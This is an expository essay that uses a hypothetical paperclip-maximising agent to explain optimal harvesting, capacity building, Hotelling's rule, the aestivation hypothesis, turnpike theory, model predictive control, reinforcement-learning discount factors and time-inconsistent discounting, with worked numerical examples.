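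A patient agent may deliberately exhaust such a base. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proved that when a stock starts close enough to its minimum viable size, and some harvesting below that size is profitable, driving the stock extinct is worth more than harvesting it continuously at any discount rate. This holds even if harvesting costs become infinite as the stock vanishes. Close to the threshold, a population grows so slowly that the wait for worthwhile harvests can be arbitrarily long, and even a low discount rate makes a distant enough harvest worth almost nothing.

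In the plantation, an agent with a discount rate of 8% should let the trees grow if it inherits 200 tonnes, but fell them all if it inherits 120. The dangerous range of starting stocks can be narrow, though. At a discount rate of 5%, the agent should stop sustaining the base only if it inherits less than about 100.4 tonnes.

The central rule alone would not reveal this, because it considers only small changes to a plan, and here a large one may be better. At a discount rate of 10%, marginal growth equals the discount rate at 300 tonnes, which yield 28 tonnes a year. That income is worth 280 tonnes today, less than the 300 tonnes the agent would get by felling the trees, so it should liquidate. Keeping a base forever is better than liquidating it only if its total growth, divided by its size, exceeds the discount rate. In the plain logistic model, the target always meets this condition. With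 the minimum viable size, growth per tonne never exceeds about 9.4%, so an agent with a higher discount rate should liquidate, even though marginal growth is 18% just above the threshold.

The starting size can also matter when there is no threshold. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that when benefits aren't proportional to the harvest and the discount rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal only if the initial stock is small. An agent that starts with a thinned forest may therefore clear it, while an agent with the same objective and a fuller forest of the same kind preserves it.

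### Maximum sustainable yield as a working target

International fishing bodies adopted maximum sustainable yield as their goal in the mid-twentieth century, and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea incorporated it. The fisheries biologist Peter Larkin had already published an epitaph for it in 1977. He objected that it put populations at too much risk, counted the benefits of fishing without the costs, and ignored other species and the differences between places.

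An agent that holds a plantation of 500 tonnes and takes exactly 50 a year has no margin for error. If a storm flattens 50 tonnes, the remaining 450 grow by only 49.5 a year. If the agent keeps taking 50, the stock shrinks by more each year and runs out after another ninety years. For most of that time, the shortfall is small enough to be mistaken for the effect of bad weather. Even without a storm, an agent that overestimates growth by a tenth and takes 55 a year uses up the plantation in forty years.

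Such errors are common because growth is hard to measure. When New Zealand set early quotas for the orange roughy, a deep-sea fish, managers assumed that it was fairly short-lived and bred quickly. By the time they learned that it starts breeding at about thirty years old, boats had taken most of the stock.

Much of this is a problem with harvesting a fixed amount more than with the target. If the agent instead takes 10% of whatever is standing each year, the forest still settles at 500 tonnes and yields 50 a year. After the storm, the agent takes 45 tonnes while the forest grows by 49.5, so the base recovers. The fastest-approach policy also corrects itself, because it stops harvesting whenever the base is below its target. Both rules still require the agent to know how much is standing.

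Keeping a safety margin also reduces output only slightly near the maximum, because the yield curve is nearly flat there. An agent that holds 600 tonnes instead of 500 gives up 2 of its 50 tonnes of annual output, but it could lose a third of that base before a fixed take of 48 tonnes a year outran the regrowth. The logistic model doesn't include the probabilities needed to decide how large a margin to keep when the agent doesn't know the threshold or shares the base with others.

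Defenders of maximum sustainable yield as a target can also argue that relying on judgement instead may work less well. In experiments, resource-management students who ran a simulated fishery on experience and judgement got far less from it in the long run than a computer that calculated that target, even when the computer used the wrong population model.

The economic objection is harder to answer. Maximum sustainable yield is the best target only if the effective discount rate is zero and harvesting a tonne costs no more from a small base than from a large one. For an optimiser with a 5% discount rate and no harvesting costs, aiming for a base of 500 tonnes instead of 375 loses 4% of the plan's value. At a 20% discount rate it loses a quarter, and the optimiser would do better to harvest the whole plantation immediately.

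## Building capacity first, or waiting for better conditions

A plantation regrows by itself, and the agent only decides how much to leave standing. A factory grows only if the agent spends output on it, and a machine makes no clips while it is building another machine. Ore in the ground does not grow, though a better furnace may later get more clips out of it. In all three cases the agent gives up clips now for more later, but the best time to stop waiting differs.

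### When to stop building

Suppose an agent has machines that can make either clips or more machines. Each unit of output is either one clip or one unit of new capacity, and k units of capacity produce a × k units of output per year. If the agent makes only machines, capacity grows at rate a. Assume that machines never wear out, that the agent cannot convert them into clips, and that it counts every clip made up to date T.

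One unit of output at date t adds 1 to the count if it is a clip. If it is a machine that makes clips from then on, it adds a × (T − t). The machine is the better choice when

a × (T − t) > 1, which means t < T − 1/a

A machine takes time 1/a to make as many clips as were given up to build it. Long before the end, the advantage of building is even greater than the inequality implies, because a new machine can first build others. The best plan is therefore to build only machines until T − 1/a, then make only clips.

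With a = 10% a year and T = 100, the agent builds for 90 years and produces for the last ten. Capacity grows by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,100. Each unit of capacity then makes one clip over those ten years, so the agent ends with about 8,100 clips for every unit of capacity it started with, compared with 10 if it had produced from the start.

| Years of building | Capacity at the switch | Clips made by year 100 |
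|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 50 | 148 | 742 |
| 80 | 2,981 | 5,962 |
| 90 | 8,103 | 8,103 |
| 95 | 13,360 | 6,680 |
| 99 | 19,930 | 1,993 |

Switching five years too late costs 18% of the total, while switching five years too early costs 9%.

The gain from building depends on how many payback times fit into the period. At 2% a year the agent should build for 50 years, but this raises its output only from 2 clips per starting unit to 2.7. At 1% the payback time is the whole century, so the agent should never build.

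The agent has to spend the last ten years making clips only because it can't turn its machines into clips. If it could convert the whole factory overnight, it would keep building machines until the last day and finish with about 22,000 clips.

The best time to switch from building machines to making clips also depends on what the agent counts. An agent that maximises clip-years gains more from clips made earlier. If clips never decay, a clip made at time t is worth T − t clip-years and a machine built at t is worth a × (T − t)²/2, so the agent should switch at T − 2/a. The table gives the year of the switch under each measure when a is 10%.

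| | No decay | 5% decay |
|---|---|---|
| Production count | 90 | 90 |
| End-date count | 90 | 91.9 |
| Clip-year count | 80 | 82.5 |

### Machines that wear out

If a share μ of the machines wears out each year, a machine built with τ years to go makes a × (1 − e^(−μτ))/μ clips before the end. It repays its cost only if τ is longer than

−ln(1 − μ/a) / μ

With a = 10% and μ = 5%, a machine takes nearly fourteen years, rather than ten, to make as many clips as were given up to build it, and the agent should switch from building machines to making clips in year 86. Capacity grows at only 5% a year while the agent builds, so the final count is 74 clips per starting unit, compared with 8,100 without wear. Building first is still far better than making clips from the start, which gives 2 per starting unit. If machines wear out at 10% a year or faster, none ever makes as many clips as were given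 up to build it, and the agent should not build at all.

After the switch, the agent should also stop replacing worn machines, because a replacement has even less time to make up for the resources used to build it. By year 100, half the factory has worn out. Machine wear therefore makes the switch come earlier, while clip decay delays it.

### Insect colonies that switch from workers to queens

Colonies of many wasp and bumblebee species face the same choice. A single queen starts each colony in spring, and the colony dies at the end of the season. Workers collect food that lets the colony raise more brood, but only new queens and males, which biologists call sexuals, can pass its genes on to next year's colonies.

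*Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (2007) restates Macevicz and Oster's model of this choice, in which a colony does best by raising only workers, then switching abruptly to raising only reproductive offspring. The date of the switch depends on the length of the season and the workers' productivity and lifespan. The thesis *Optimal time–energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects* places the switch about one generation before the season ends, and uses its model to explain the sudden switch in the wasps *Polistes fuscatus* and *Vespa orientalis*.

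The 2007 article gives figures for a small bee, *Lasioglossum malachurum*, near Würzburg in Germany. Its season has about 50 foraging days, and a worker has about a 95% chance of surviving each day and provides for about 0.15 offspring a day. On those figures, a worker takes about eight days to raise as much brood as the colony gave up to produce it. The colony should therefore stop raising workers about eight days before the season ends.

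In fact, this bee switches gradually, raising workers and sexuals together for a time, as do several other species. Biologists have usually explained this as insurance against seasons of unpredictable length. The article tested that explanation by varying the season's length from year to year. It measured success by the geometric mean over the years, because one disastrous season reduces every later generation. More variation made the best switch earlier, but the switch remained abrupt for realistic amounts of variation. Weather and flowering records suggested that season length for the Würzburg bee has a standard deviation of about five days, too little to explain a gradual switch.

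Diminishing returns are another possible cause. According to the thesis, a colony can do best by raising both kinds at once if each extra unit of resources produces less than the one before. The article also mentions slowing colony growth and conflict between the queen and her workers as possible causes, but tests neither.

### Returns that fall as the base grows

No factory can keep growing at 10% a year. Machines compete for space, energy and the richest ore, and each addition to a large factory contributes less than the last. Tannira and Bettencourt treat animals in this way, using a standard growth model in which a body's energy intake rises with the three-quarter power of its mass and its upkeep rises in proportion to mass. With a production base in place of a body, this becomes

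h(k) = A k^(3/4) − μ k

where A sets how productive the base is. As with the plantation, a linear agent with no end date should let the base grow until h'(k) = ρ, which here gives the target

k* = ( 3A / (4(μ + ρ)) )⁴

For an animal, k* is the size at which it should stop growing and start to breed. Upkeep takes the place of wear, and ρ is the death rate plus the growth rate of the population. Because of the fourth power, a 10% rise in μ + ρ reduces the best adult size by almost a third, so animals that face more danger should mature at a smaller size.

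For a factory with A = 4/3 and wear of 5% a year, starting from one unit, the targets are these.

| Effective discount rate | Target base | Years of building | Steady yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 256 | 10 | 73 |
| 10% | 1,975 | 20 | 296 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 35 | 833 |
| 0% | 160,000 | 108 | 2,667 |

The last row is for an agent that compares plans by their long-run yearly output. Past 160,000 units, adding another machine would reduce output because its upkeep exceeds what it adds. This agent maintains a base sixteen times as large as the 5% agent's and gets a little over three times the output.

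A linear maximiser with a 5% discount rate makes nothing for 35 years and then 833 clips a year. If each further clip on the same date is worth less than the one before, the agent should not leave those years empty. The British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out the theory for such cases in 1928, when he was 25. Attanasio, in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, argues that the article sowed the seeds of the theory of optimal growth, which David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans developed in 1965. Economists call the result the Keynes–Ramsey rule:

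growth rate of output = (marginal return on the base − μ − rate at which the date weight falls) / η

η measures how strongly returns on output diminish, and the marginal return is what one more machine produces in a year, before subtracting wear. The rule is the earlier h'(k) = ρ, rearranged to give the growth of output.

Suppose the date weight falls by 5% a year and η is 1. When the factory has reached 1,975 units, one more machine returns 15% of its cost a year. After subtracting 5% for wear and 5% for the date weight, output grows at 5% a year. If η is 2, it grows at 2.5%. At 10,000 units, one more machine returns 10%, and growth stops.

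This agent makes some clips from the first year, so its factory grows more slowly than the linear agent's. Both factories still approach 10,000 units and 833 clips a year, because diminishing returns on the machines set the final size. Diminishing returns on the clips affect only how the agent reaches that size.

### Ore that nothing renews

A fixed stock of ore has zero marginal growth, so under the Keynes–Ramsey rule, output falls at a rate of ρ₀/η, where ρ₀ is the rate at which the date weight falls. An agent with 1,000 tonnes of ore, a ρ₀ of 5% and an η of 1 uses 50 tonnes a year at first, reduces that amount by 5% a year, and never quite runs out. A linear agent with the same ore and discount rate uses it all immediately, unless a tonne will be worth more later.

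The economist Harold Hotelling studied a mine owner in this position. If the owner's margin, the price of the ore minus the cost of extracting it, rises faster than the discount rate, the owner should leave the ore in the ground. If it rises more slowly, the owner should sell everything now. As Tannira and Bettencourt explain, the price would collapse if all owners sold at once. A market can settle only when owners are indifferent between selling now and later, which requires the margin to rise at exactly the discount rate, a result known as Hotelling's rule.

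A paperclip maximiser doesn't sell its clips, and no market makes it indifferent. For this agent, the number of clips it can make from a tonne takes the place of the price. If that number grows at rate e, a share μ of the stock leaks away each year, and the effective discount rate is ρ, the agent should wait while

e > μ + ρ

Suppose furnaces are improving by 8% a year and the rate of improvement halves every twenty years. The ore loses 1% a year to rust, and the discount rate is also 1%. The agent should wait 40 years, until improvement has slowed to 2% a year, the combined rate of rust and discounting. A tonne of ore then makes 5.6 times as many clips as it does today. After allowing for rust and discounting, waiting is worth 2.5 times as much as using the ore now. If the agent waits 100 years, waiting is worth only about 1.3 times as much, even though the furnaces are still getting better.

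The calculation assumes that the agent can process the whole stock quickly once the date arrives. Otherwise, it has to start earlier. The calculation also assumes that the furnaces will improve without using any ore. If improving them takes ore, the agent has to use part of the stock now, so it is building capacity as well as waiting.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, applied this reasoning on the largest scale. They were trying to explain why we see no alien civilisations. Their suggestion, the aestivation hypothesis, is that advanced civilisations gather resources early and then lie dormant until the universe is much colder. (Aestivation is the summer counterpart of hibernation.)

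The argument concerns civilisations that want to compute as much as possible. Any computer must eventually erase information, if only to correct its errors, and erasing one bit requires energy proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat. Space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and the radiation that fills it cools exponentially as the universe expands. After about 1.4 trillion years, it stops cooling at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A joule would then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does today. By this estimate, the Earth's mass, converted to energy at that date, could power more computation than the observable universe could now.

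The wait ends because the temperature has a floor. If it kept falling, waiting longer would always be better, and the civilisation would never compute anything. Sandberg and colleagues also mention an earlier stopping point, in about 270 billion years, after which heat is no longer the main source of errors and further cooling helps less.

The gain from waiting is large but slow, since a factor of 10³⁰ over 1.4 trillion years is growth of only about one part in twenty billion a year. If the effective discount rate is one part in ten billion a year, far below any rate in the earlier examples, waiting for the floor makes the resources worth about 10⁻³¹ of their value today. One-off losses matter much less, because a civilisation that loses nine tenths of its stock once still gains a factor of 10²⁹.

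Sandberg and colleagues found that the losses during the wait would be small compared with the gain from waiting. Stars turn only about 0.07% of their mass into light over their lifetimes, and about 2.5% of the matter that goes into star formation ends up in black holes. They also argue that a mature civilisation would discount the future very little, and that it could suspend its own experience so that it wouldn't feel the wait. Suspending experience would not help an agent whose objective discounts calendar time.

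Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that waiting brings no such gain under present conditions. They argue that a computer uses up order, or negentropy, which is the gap between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could be. One bit of order erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of space. A civilisation with one hot tank and one cold tank can run an engine between them and put the waste heat into the cold tank. It can keep erasing errors until the two temperatures are equal, and the number of erasures is the same whether it begins today or in a trillion years.

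Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assumed that the waste heat must go into the background radiation of space. According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting is beneficial only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all the temperature differences and other order in that matter.

In that final state, patience does pay in their simple model. The number of erasures from a tank at temperature T_R, when the surroundings are at T, is proportional to

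T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

For a tank at 300 kelvin and surroundings at 3 kelvin, this is about 94. If the civilisation waits until the surroundings have cooled to 0.3 kelvin, the figure is about 992. A civilisation that uses every small temperature difference as soon as it appears gets the first 94 and almost nothing more, because a large difference never builds up.

Even then, a civilisation with some unclaimed matter left could enclose part of the background radiation in insulated containers and use it as another tank, so falling temperatures would be a reason to acquire more matter. Bennett and colleagues caution that their model leaves out much of the physics of an expanding universe, which could undermine both their argument and the one they criticise.

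The reply makes the stronger case about the present day, because it derives the gain from an explicit model and identifies the assumption the gain depends on. Bennett and colleagues also extend the argument beyond computing to any project that moves matter into a chosen arrangement and loses energy only to friction, and making paperclips is such a project. In any case, a colder universe would let a paperclip maximiser make more clips only if energy, rather than metal, limits its output.

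### Working slowly and starting late

Both sides accept that a computer can do more computation with a fixed supply of energy by running slowly. In Sandberg and colleagues' model, a civilisation's own waste heat warms it, and total computation is proportional to power^(−1/4), so cutting power to a sixteenth doubles the total. Bennett and colleagues point to friction, which wastes half as much energy when an operation takes twice as long. Hanson's *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a plain-language account of the reply, concludes that a civilisation might run slowly but should want to start as soon as possible.

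An agent that delays spending its resources has no reason to delay collecting them. The opening post of a LessWrong discussion titled *That is not dead which can eternal lie* accepts the physics of the original article but says its conclusions are probably wrong, because a dormant civilisation would still want to gather stray stars and cosmic dust. One commenter adds that the losses may be small compared with a factor of 10³⁰ but are still astronomical, so preventing them should lead to visible engineering.

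The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so a civilisation that delays collecting resources can collect fewer of them. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation expanding at 99% of the speed of light can reach about 36 times as much matter as one expanding at half the speed of light. They also connect their hypothesis to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", an essay on what is lost by delaying technological development. They argue that if waiting makes the distant future more valuable, it also becomes more important to reduce the risks that could prevent a civilisation from reaching that future. Even on their view, then, a civilisation that plans to sleep for a trillion years needs to start gathering resources and reducing those risks soon, before it sleeps.

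### A faster base as a discount rate

Even a patient agent should clear a forest if machines made from the wood would multiply faster than the forest grows. If the machines multiply at rate g, a tonne of wood harvested today becomes e^(g × s) tonnes by date s, so g acts as a discount rate on wood harvested later.

Tannira and Bettencourt derive a budget for an agent whose base grows at a constant rate g, whatever its size. If each unit of output at date s is multiplied by e^(−g × s), the total over all dates equals the base the agent holds today. The growth rate therefore determines how much of today's base a unit of output uses at each date. When g is 10% a year, a clip made today uses one unit, and a clip made in 50 years uses less than 0.007 units. Because a later clip always uses less of today's base, an agent with no time preference and no end date could go on building forever.

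For any slower base, the target is the size at which marginal growth equals g. The plantation's targets at different discount rates therefore also apply to an agent with no time preference, once g replaces ρ. If its machines grow at 8%, for example, it should keep 300 tonnes standing instead of 500.

The return the agent should require from the forest is the larger of its effective discount rate and the machines' growth rate, not their sum. If the discount rate is 1% and machines grow at 8%, it should require an 8% return from the forest, because impatience reduces the value of later clips from either base equally. A danger that threatens only the slower base, however, does add to the required return. The biological formula adds the death rate to the population's growth rate because an animal that delays breeding may die before it breeds, while offspring already born can go on multiplying.

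Opportunity cost can also be a reason to stop waiting for better technology. If furnaces improve by 4% a year and machines multiply at 10%, the agent gains more by turning ore into machines now than by leaving it in the ground, because the machines can still use the better furnaces later.

But the growth rate g applies only while the faster base can keep absorbing material at that rate. A base that grew continuously at 10% a year would multiply by about 10⁴³ in a thousand years, so the rate must eventually fall. An agent that ignored this could destroy a slower base it would later want.

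Suppose machines multiply at 25% a year for 30 years, after which more of them add nothing to output. Until then, machines grow faster than even the youngest forest, so the basic comparison favours felling every tree. The last tonne of wood becomes about 1,800 tonnes by year 30 if it is put into machines today, but a forest of only 288 tonnes if it is left standing. Less than five years later, that forest reaches 500 tonnes and can supply 50 tonnes a year. After about 36 years of harvests, the standing tonne has contributed more. An agent with no time preference and a long enough horizon should therefore clear most of the plantation at once but keep enough trees to regrow it.

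## Fixed deadlines, moving windows and discount rates

An agent that builds a machine or leaves a tree standing gives up resources now to get more later. Its objective determines how long the machine or tree has to make up for that loss. The objective may stop at a fixed date, such as the end of year 100. It may cover a moving window, such as the next five years from the current date. Or it may count all future years but give each later year less weight. Agents with these objectives can treat the same base very differently.

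The plantation and factory figures below come from solving the models in the earlier sections, not from the literature. The plantation again holds up to 1,000 tonnes and grows at up to 20% a year. The agent's machines can now harvest at most 150 tonnes a year.

### The turnpike and the final run

Suppose a production maximiser starts with the full plantation, doesn't discount, and counts clips until year 100. It should harvest 150 tonnes a year for 4.4 years, until 500 tonnes are left. It should then hold the plantation at that size, where growth is fastest, by harvesting 50 tonnes a year for 91 years. For the last 4.4 years it should harvest 150 tonnes a year again, which leaves no trees at year 100.

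This plan makes 5,870 tonnes of clips. Keeping the 500 tonnes of trees standing to the end would make 5,435, and cutting down all the trees at the start would make 1,306. The final run takes 4.4 years because the machines must cut the 500 tonnes and another 153 that grow during the run. The agent would run out of trees before the deadline if it started the run earlier, and would leave wood uncut if it started later.

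Moving the deadline changes only how long the agent stays at 500 tonnes in the middle of the run. It spends 8.7 years away from that level whether it has twenty years or a thousand. With less than 8.7 years, it harvests at full speed throughout.

The economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named this pattern in 1958 after the turnpike, an American toll motorway. On a long enough journey, a driver does best to join the fast road and leave it near the destination, even if that adds some distance at each end. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, illustrate the pattern with a fishery, using three starting densities and three deadlines. In all three plans, the fish density moves to 55% of the highest the habitat can sustain, stays there, and moves away shortly before the deadline.

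The pattern requires a steady state that the agent can reach and whose average result is at least as good as that of any other state it could stay in forever. Reaching that state can take longer than the deadline allows. For example, the factory with diminishing returns has its highest steady output at 160,000 units, which take 108 years to build, so an agent with a 100-year deadline never gets there.

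A final run can also be gradual. A clip-year maximiser with permanent clips has an effective discount rate of one divided by the time left, so its target stock shrinks as the deadline approaches. It should hold 450 tonnes with fifty years left, 375 with twenty and 250 with ten, and fell the last tree five years before the end. After that, the clip-years gained from each new clip would fall at a faster rate than any tree can grow.

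### What the base is worth at the deadline

The production maximiser makes its final run because a tonne of wood left standing at the deadline adds nothing to its count. If its designers add a credit of one tonne of clips for each tonne still standing, the run no longer raises its score, and the agent holds 500 tonnes to the last day.

A smaller credit may have no effect. If the agent starts its run one day later, it loses a day of the extra output, at 100 tonnes a year, and leaves a day's harvest standing, at 150 tonnes a year. It therefore gives up two thirds of a tonne of clips for each tonne left standing, and it still fells everything if the credit is below that. With a credit of 0.8, it makes a shorter run and stops with 146 tonnes left. As the forest thins below 500 tonnes it regrows less, so the machines clear each further tonne faster and the run produces less extra output per tonne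 cleared. This falls from one tonne of clips at the start to 0.8 at 146 tonnes.

Designers could instead require the agent to leave a certain amount. If they require 500 tonnes, the agent stays on the turnpike to the end. If they require 700, it has to leave the turnpike to build up the base, harvesting nothing for the last 4.2 years. More generally, according to Faulwasser and Grüne, the plan departs from the steady state near the end whenever the end conditions, or the value placed on the base, don't match that state.

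Even without an end condition, the optimal path leaves the turnpike as the deadline approaches. *Entry and leaving arcs of turnpikes* (2023) reports that in that case the last stretch ends in the same state whatever the deadline. For the plantation that state is bare land, so postponing the deadline by a million years delays the clearing, but the land is still cleared completely.

### A window that moves with the agent

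Long plans are hard to compute, and small errors in the model spoil them, so engineers often use receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control. The controller works out the best plan for a short window, carries out only the first part, and then plans again from the state the system has reached, over a window of the same length.

An agent with a five-year planning window and 500 tonnes of forest plans to hold the forest for about seven months and then clear it. When it plans again the next day, the clearing is still about seven months away, so it holds the 500 tonnes indefinitely, even though every plan ends with clearing the forest.

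If the window is shorter than 4.4 years, the agent can't clear 500 tonnes in time, so it starts cutting at once. It keeps cutting until the forest is just small enough to clear within one window. The forest settles at that size, because when it is any smaller the agent has time to spare and lets the trees grow.

| Window | Base held | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 72 | 13 |
| 1 year | 137 | 24 |
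| 2 years | 256 | 38 |
| 3 years | 363 | 46 |
| 4.4 years or more | 500 | 50 |

The table assumes the agent re-plans continuously. If it re-plans once a year, it carries out a full year of each plan, so it needs a window of 5.4 years to stay at 500.

Faster machines make a short-sighted agent more restrained. If it could harvest 1,000 tonnes a year, it would keep the forest at 500 tonnes with a window of just over six months, because it could always put off clearing it until the last moment. If it could harvest only 60 tonnes a year, it would need a window of about 26 years.

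*Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (2026) shows the same behaviour in a model of a government that balances economic activity against infections. When the optimiser plans for a fixed number of days, it opens the economy too early near the end because it ignores what happens afterwards. When it keeps re-planning over a moving window, it stays at the best steady level, provided the window is at least 35 days.

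*On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method* (Breiten and Pfeiffer, 2018) proves that, for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the moving-window result approaches the true optimum exponentially fast as the window lengthens. The method assigns a value to the state at the end of each window, derived from the best steady state. In the plantation, the corresponding value is one tonne of clips per tonne standing, and with that credit even a two-year window keeps the forest at 500.

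Alamir and Pannocchia (2020), in *A new formulation of Economic Model Predictive Control without terminal constraint*, report that engineers generally think a controller with a short window needs a condition on its final state. They propose a formulation with a short window and no such condition.

### The builder that never makes a clip

The same re-planning that saves the forest can stop a factory from ever making clips. An agent whose machines reproduce at 10% a year should build more machines until ten years before its deadline and then make clips. If it plans over a moving twenty-year window, the deadline is always twenty years away. Every day it builds more machines and plans to start on clips in ten years, so it never makes any.

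If the window is shorter than ten years, a new machine can't produce as much within it as was used to build the machine, so the agent never builds. Its output stays at the starting level forever, even if it has a thousand years. At exactly ten years, the agent is indifferent between building and not building. Giving it credit for machines left at the end of the window only lowers the window length at which it switches from never building to always building.

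Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a smaller example. An agent can collect a reward once, and the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead waits forever and gets nothing, because the next step always offers a larger reward than the present one. An agent that gives each step 90% of the weight of the one before should collect at the third step.

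Lattimore and Hutter call this the worst behaviour of its kind, but they point out that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth and seldom have this problem. They suggest that most strategic games don't reward endless postponement. A base that can always grow a little more does reward postponement, so a moving window is riskier for a builder than for a chess program.

### The discount factor and the length of a step

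In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its designers usually set a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward j steps away by γ^j. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has 37% of its full weight.

The weights of all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. A steady 50 clips per step is then worth 5,000 in total, as much as 100 undiscounted steps. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (Barfuss and Mann, 2021) multiplies the total by 1 − γ, which returns it to the scale of a single step's reward, here 50.

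37% of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon, so it isn't a cut-off. It also affects behaviour differently from a window of the same length. The agent with a two-year window held 256 tonnes, as would an agent with a discount rate of 9.8% a year, whose effective horizon is about ten years. An agent with an effective horizon of two years has a discount rate of about 50% and clears the plantation. The two differ because discounting reduces a reward's weight with every step of delay, even over the two years that the window weights equally.

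A discount factor of γ per step is a discount rate of −ln γ per step, so the same γ gives different annual rates for agents that act at different intervals. The table shows what an agent with γ = 0.99 and an infinite horizon should do with the plantation.

| Length of a step | Weight of a clip one year later | Base held | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.99 | 475 | 50 |
| 3 months | 0.96 | 399 | 48 |
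| 1 month | 0.89 | 198 | 32 |
| 1 week | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that acts once a day with γ = 0.99 should keep a base only if it grows by more than about 1% a day, or about 39-fold in a year. No forest grows that fast, so the agent would clear the plantation even though 0.99 looks like a patient setting.

If designers shorten the time step, they have to raise the discount factor γ to keep the agent's preferences the same. A factor of 0.99 per year becomes about 0.99997 per day. If they leave γ unchanged and let the agent act twice as often, they halve its horizon in calendar time, perhaps without noticing.

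The advantage of exponential weights over a deadline is that they weight next year relative to this year in the same way every year, so the target never moves and there is no final run. The disadvantage is that the target is below 500 tonnes at any positive discount rate. An agent that compares plans by their long-run yearly output would avoid both problems, but it has others, which come from counting output over an endless future.

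### Plans that the agent later abandons

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, when the choice is between $100 now and $110 the next day, some of them take the $100, even though the only change is that the money is nearer. Decision theorists call such preferences time-inconsistent.

One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a clip s years away has a weight of 1/(1 + κs). The effective discount rate is then κ/(1 + κs), which falls as the delay grows. With κ = 10%, the rate is 10% a year for a clip available now, 5% for one ten years away and 2.5% for one thirty years away.

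Suppose an agent with these weights and a very distant deadline holds 250 tonnes of forest. Its best plan is to harvest only 12.5 tonnes a year at first and let the forest recover to 375 tonnes by year 10 and 475 by year 90. Yearly output rises towards 50.

The next day it plans again. It now measures delay from the new date, so the rate on immediate output is 10% again, and the best base for that rate is 250 tonnes. The forest has grown slightly beyond that, so the agent fells the extra growth and, as it did the day before, plans to let the forest recover from then on. Because it repeats this every day, it takes 37.5 tonnes a year and keeps the forest at 250 tonnes forever, even though it always intends to let it grow to 475.

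Procrastination has the same structure. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker who can either endure quitting now or face a painful death later. At every moment, the smoker's best plan is to quit later, so they never quit.

In the plantation, the damage stops at 250 tonnes because a thinner forest has higher marginal growth. In *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate*, however, Duncan, Hepburn and Papachristodoulou (2011) found that repeatedly restarting the optimisation can reduce a fish stock to a level where the best remaining policy is to harvest it to extinction. They relate this to the collapse of the Peruvian anchovy fishery in the 1970s.

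Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that if weights depend only on the delay from the present, exponential weights are the only consistent ones. Lattimore and Hutter extended this to agents whose weights can change with age. An agent keeps to its plans in every environment only if its weights at each later date are proportional to its original weights for the remaining dates. A fixed deadline meets this condition, because a clip made in year 60 counts fully from any earlier date, but a moving window does not, because year 60 counts for nothing until the window reaches it.

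Small departures from the test do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter proved that the loss is at most the sum of the changes in the weights from one step to the next, so rounding errors in γ can't cause a large loss. Cutting off exponential weights after enough steps is also safe. With γ = 0.99, the steps beyond the thousandth carry less than 0.005% of the total weight.

Hyperbolic weights can also pass the test if the agent fixes them to the calendar. Tannira and Bettencourt show how such weights can arise when an agent faces a constant yearly risk of destruction but doesn't know how large it is. If the agent's best estimate of the risk is 10%, averaging over the possibilities can give exactly the hyperbolic weights above. An agent that survives ten years has evidence that the risk is smaller, and its best estimate falls to 5%. It then wants 375 tonnes standing, as it had planned. It becomes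 inconsistent only if it ignores its own survival and keeps resetting its estimate to 10%.

### What commitment changes

An agent that foresees its own change of mind can either bind itself to today's plan or choose the best plan among those it will actually follow. Strotz described both options.

The second option is safer than naive planning but can still waste opportunities. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a reward worth 8 to it now or hold out for a plan worth 9. If it holds out, its preferences will change at the next step, and it will pick an outcome worth only 5 by its present weights. It should therefore take the reward of 8. An agent that expects to overharvest next year has a similar reason to harvest more today, since the trees it spares may not last as long as its present plan requires.

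Foresight can also help the two-step agent that waited forever. If it treated its later selves as players in a game, it would find a policy that all of them would keep to, such as collecting at the second step for a reward of 2/3. But collecting at the first step for 1/2 is also part of a stable policy, and in general such policies needn't be unique. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to give agents consistent weights.

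Binding the agent to its first plan has very different effects on the three agents that re-plan.

| | Re-plans every day | Bound to its first plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plantation of 500 tonnes, 20-year window | 50 tonnes a year forever | 50 a year for 15.6 years, then clears the forest |
| Builder, 20-year window | no clips | 36% more clips over the 20 years than if it had never built |
| Plantation of 250 tonnes, hyperbolic weights | 37.5 tonnes a year, forest stays at 250 | output rises towards 50, forest recovers towards 500 |

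The hyperbolic agent makes less than 37.5 tonnes a year for the first seven years after binding itself. Its total catches up in year 20, and over a century it makes about 4,660 tonnes instead of 3,750.

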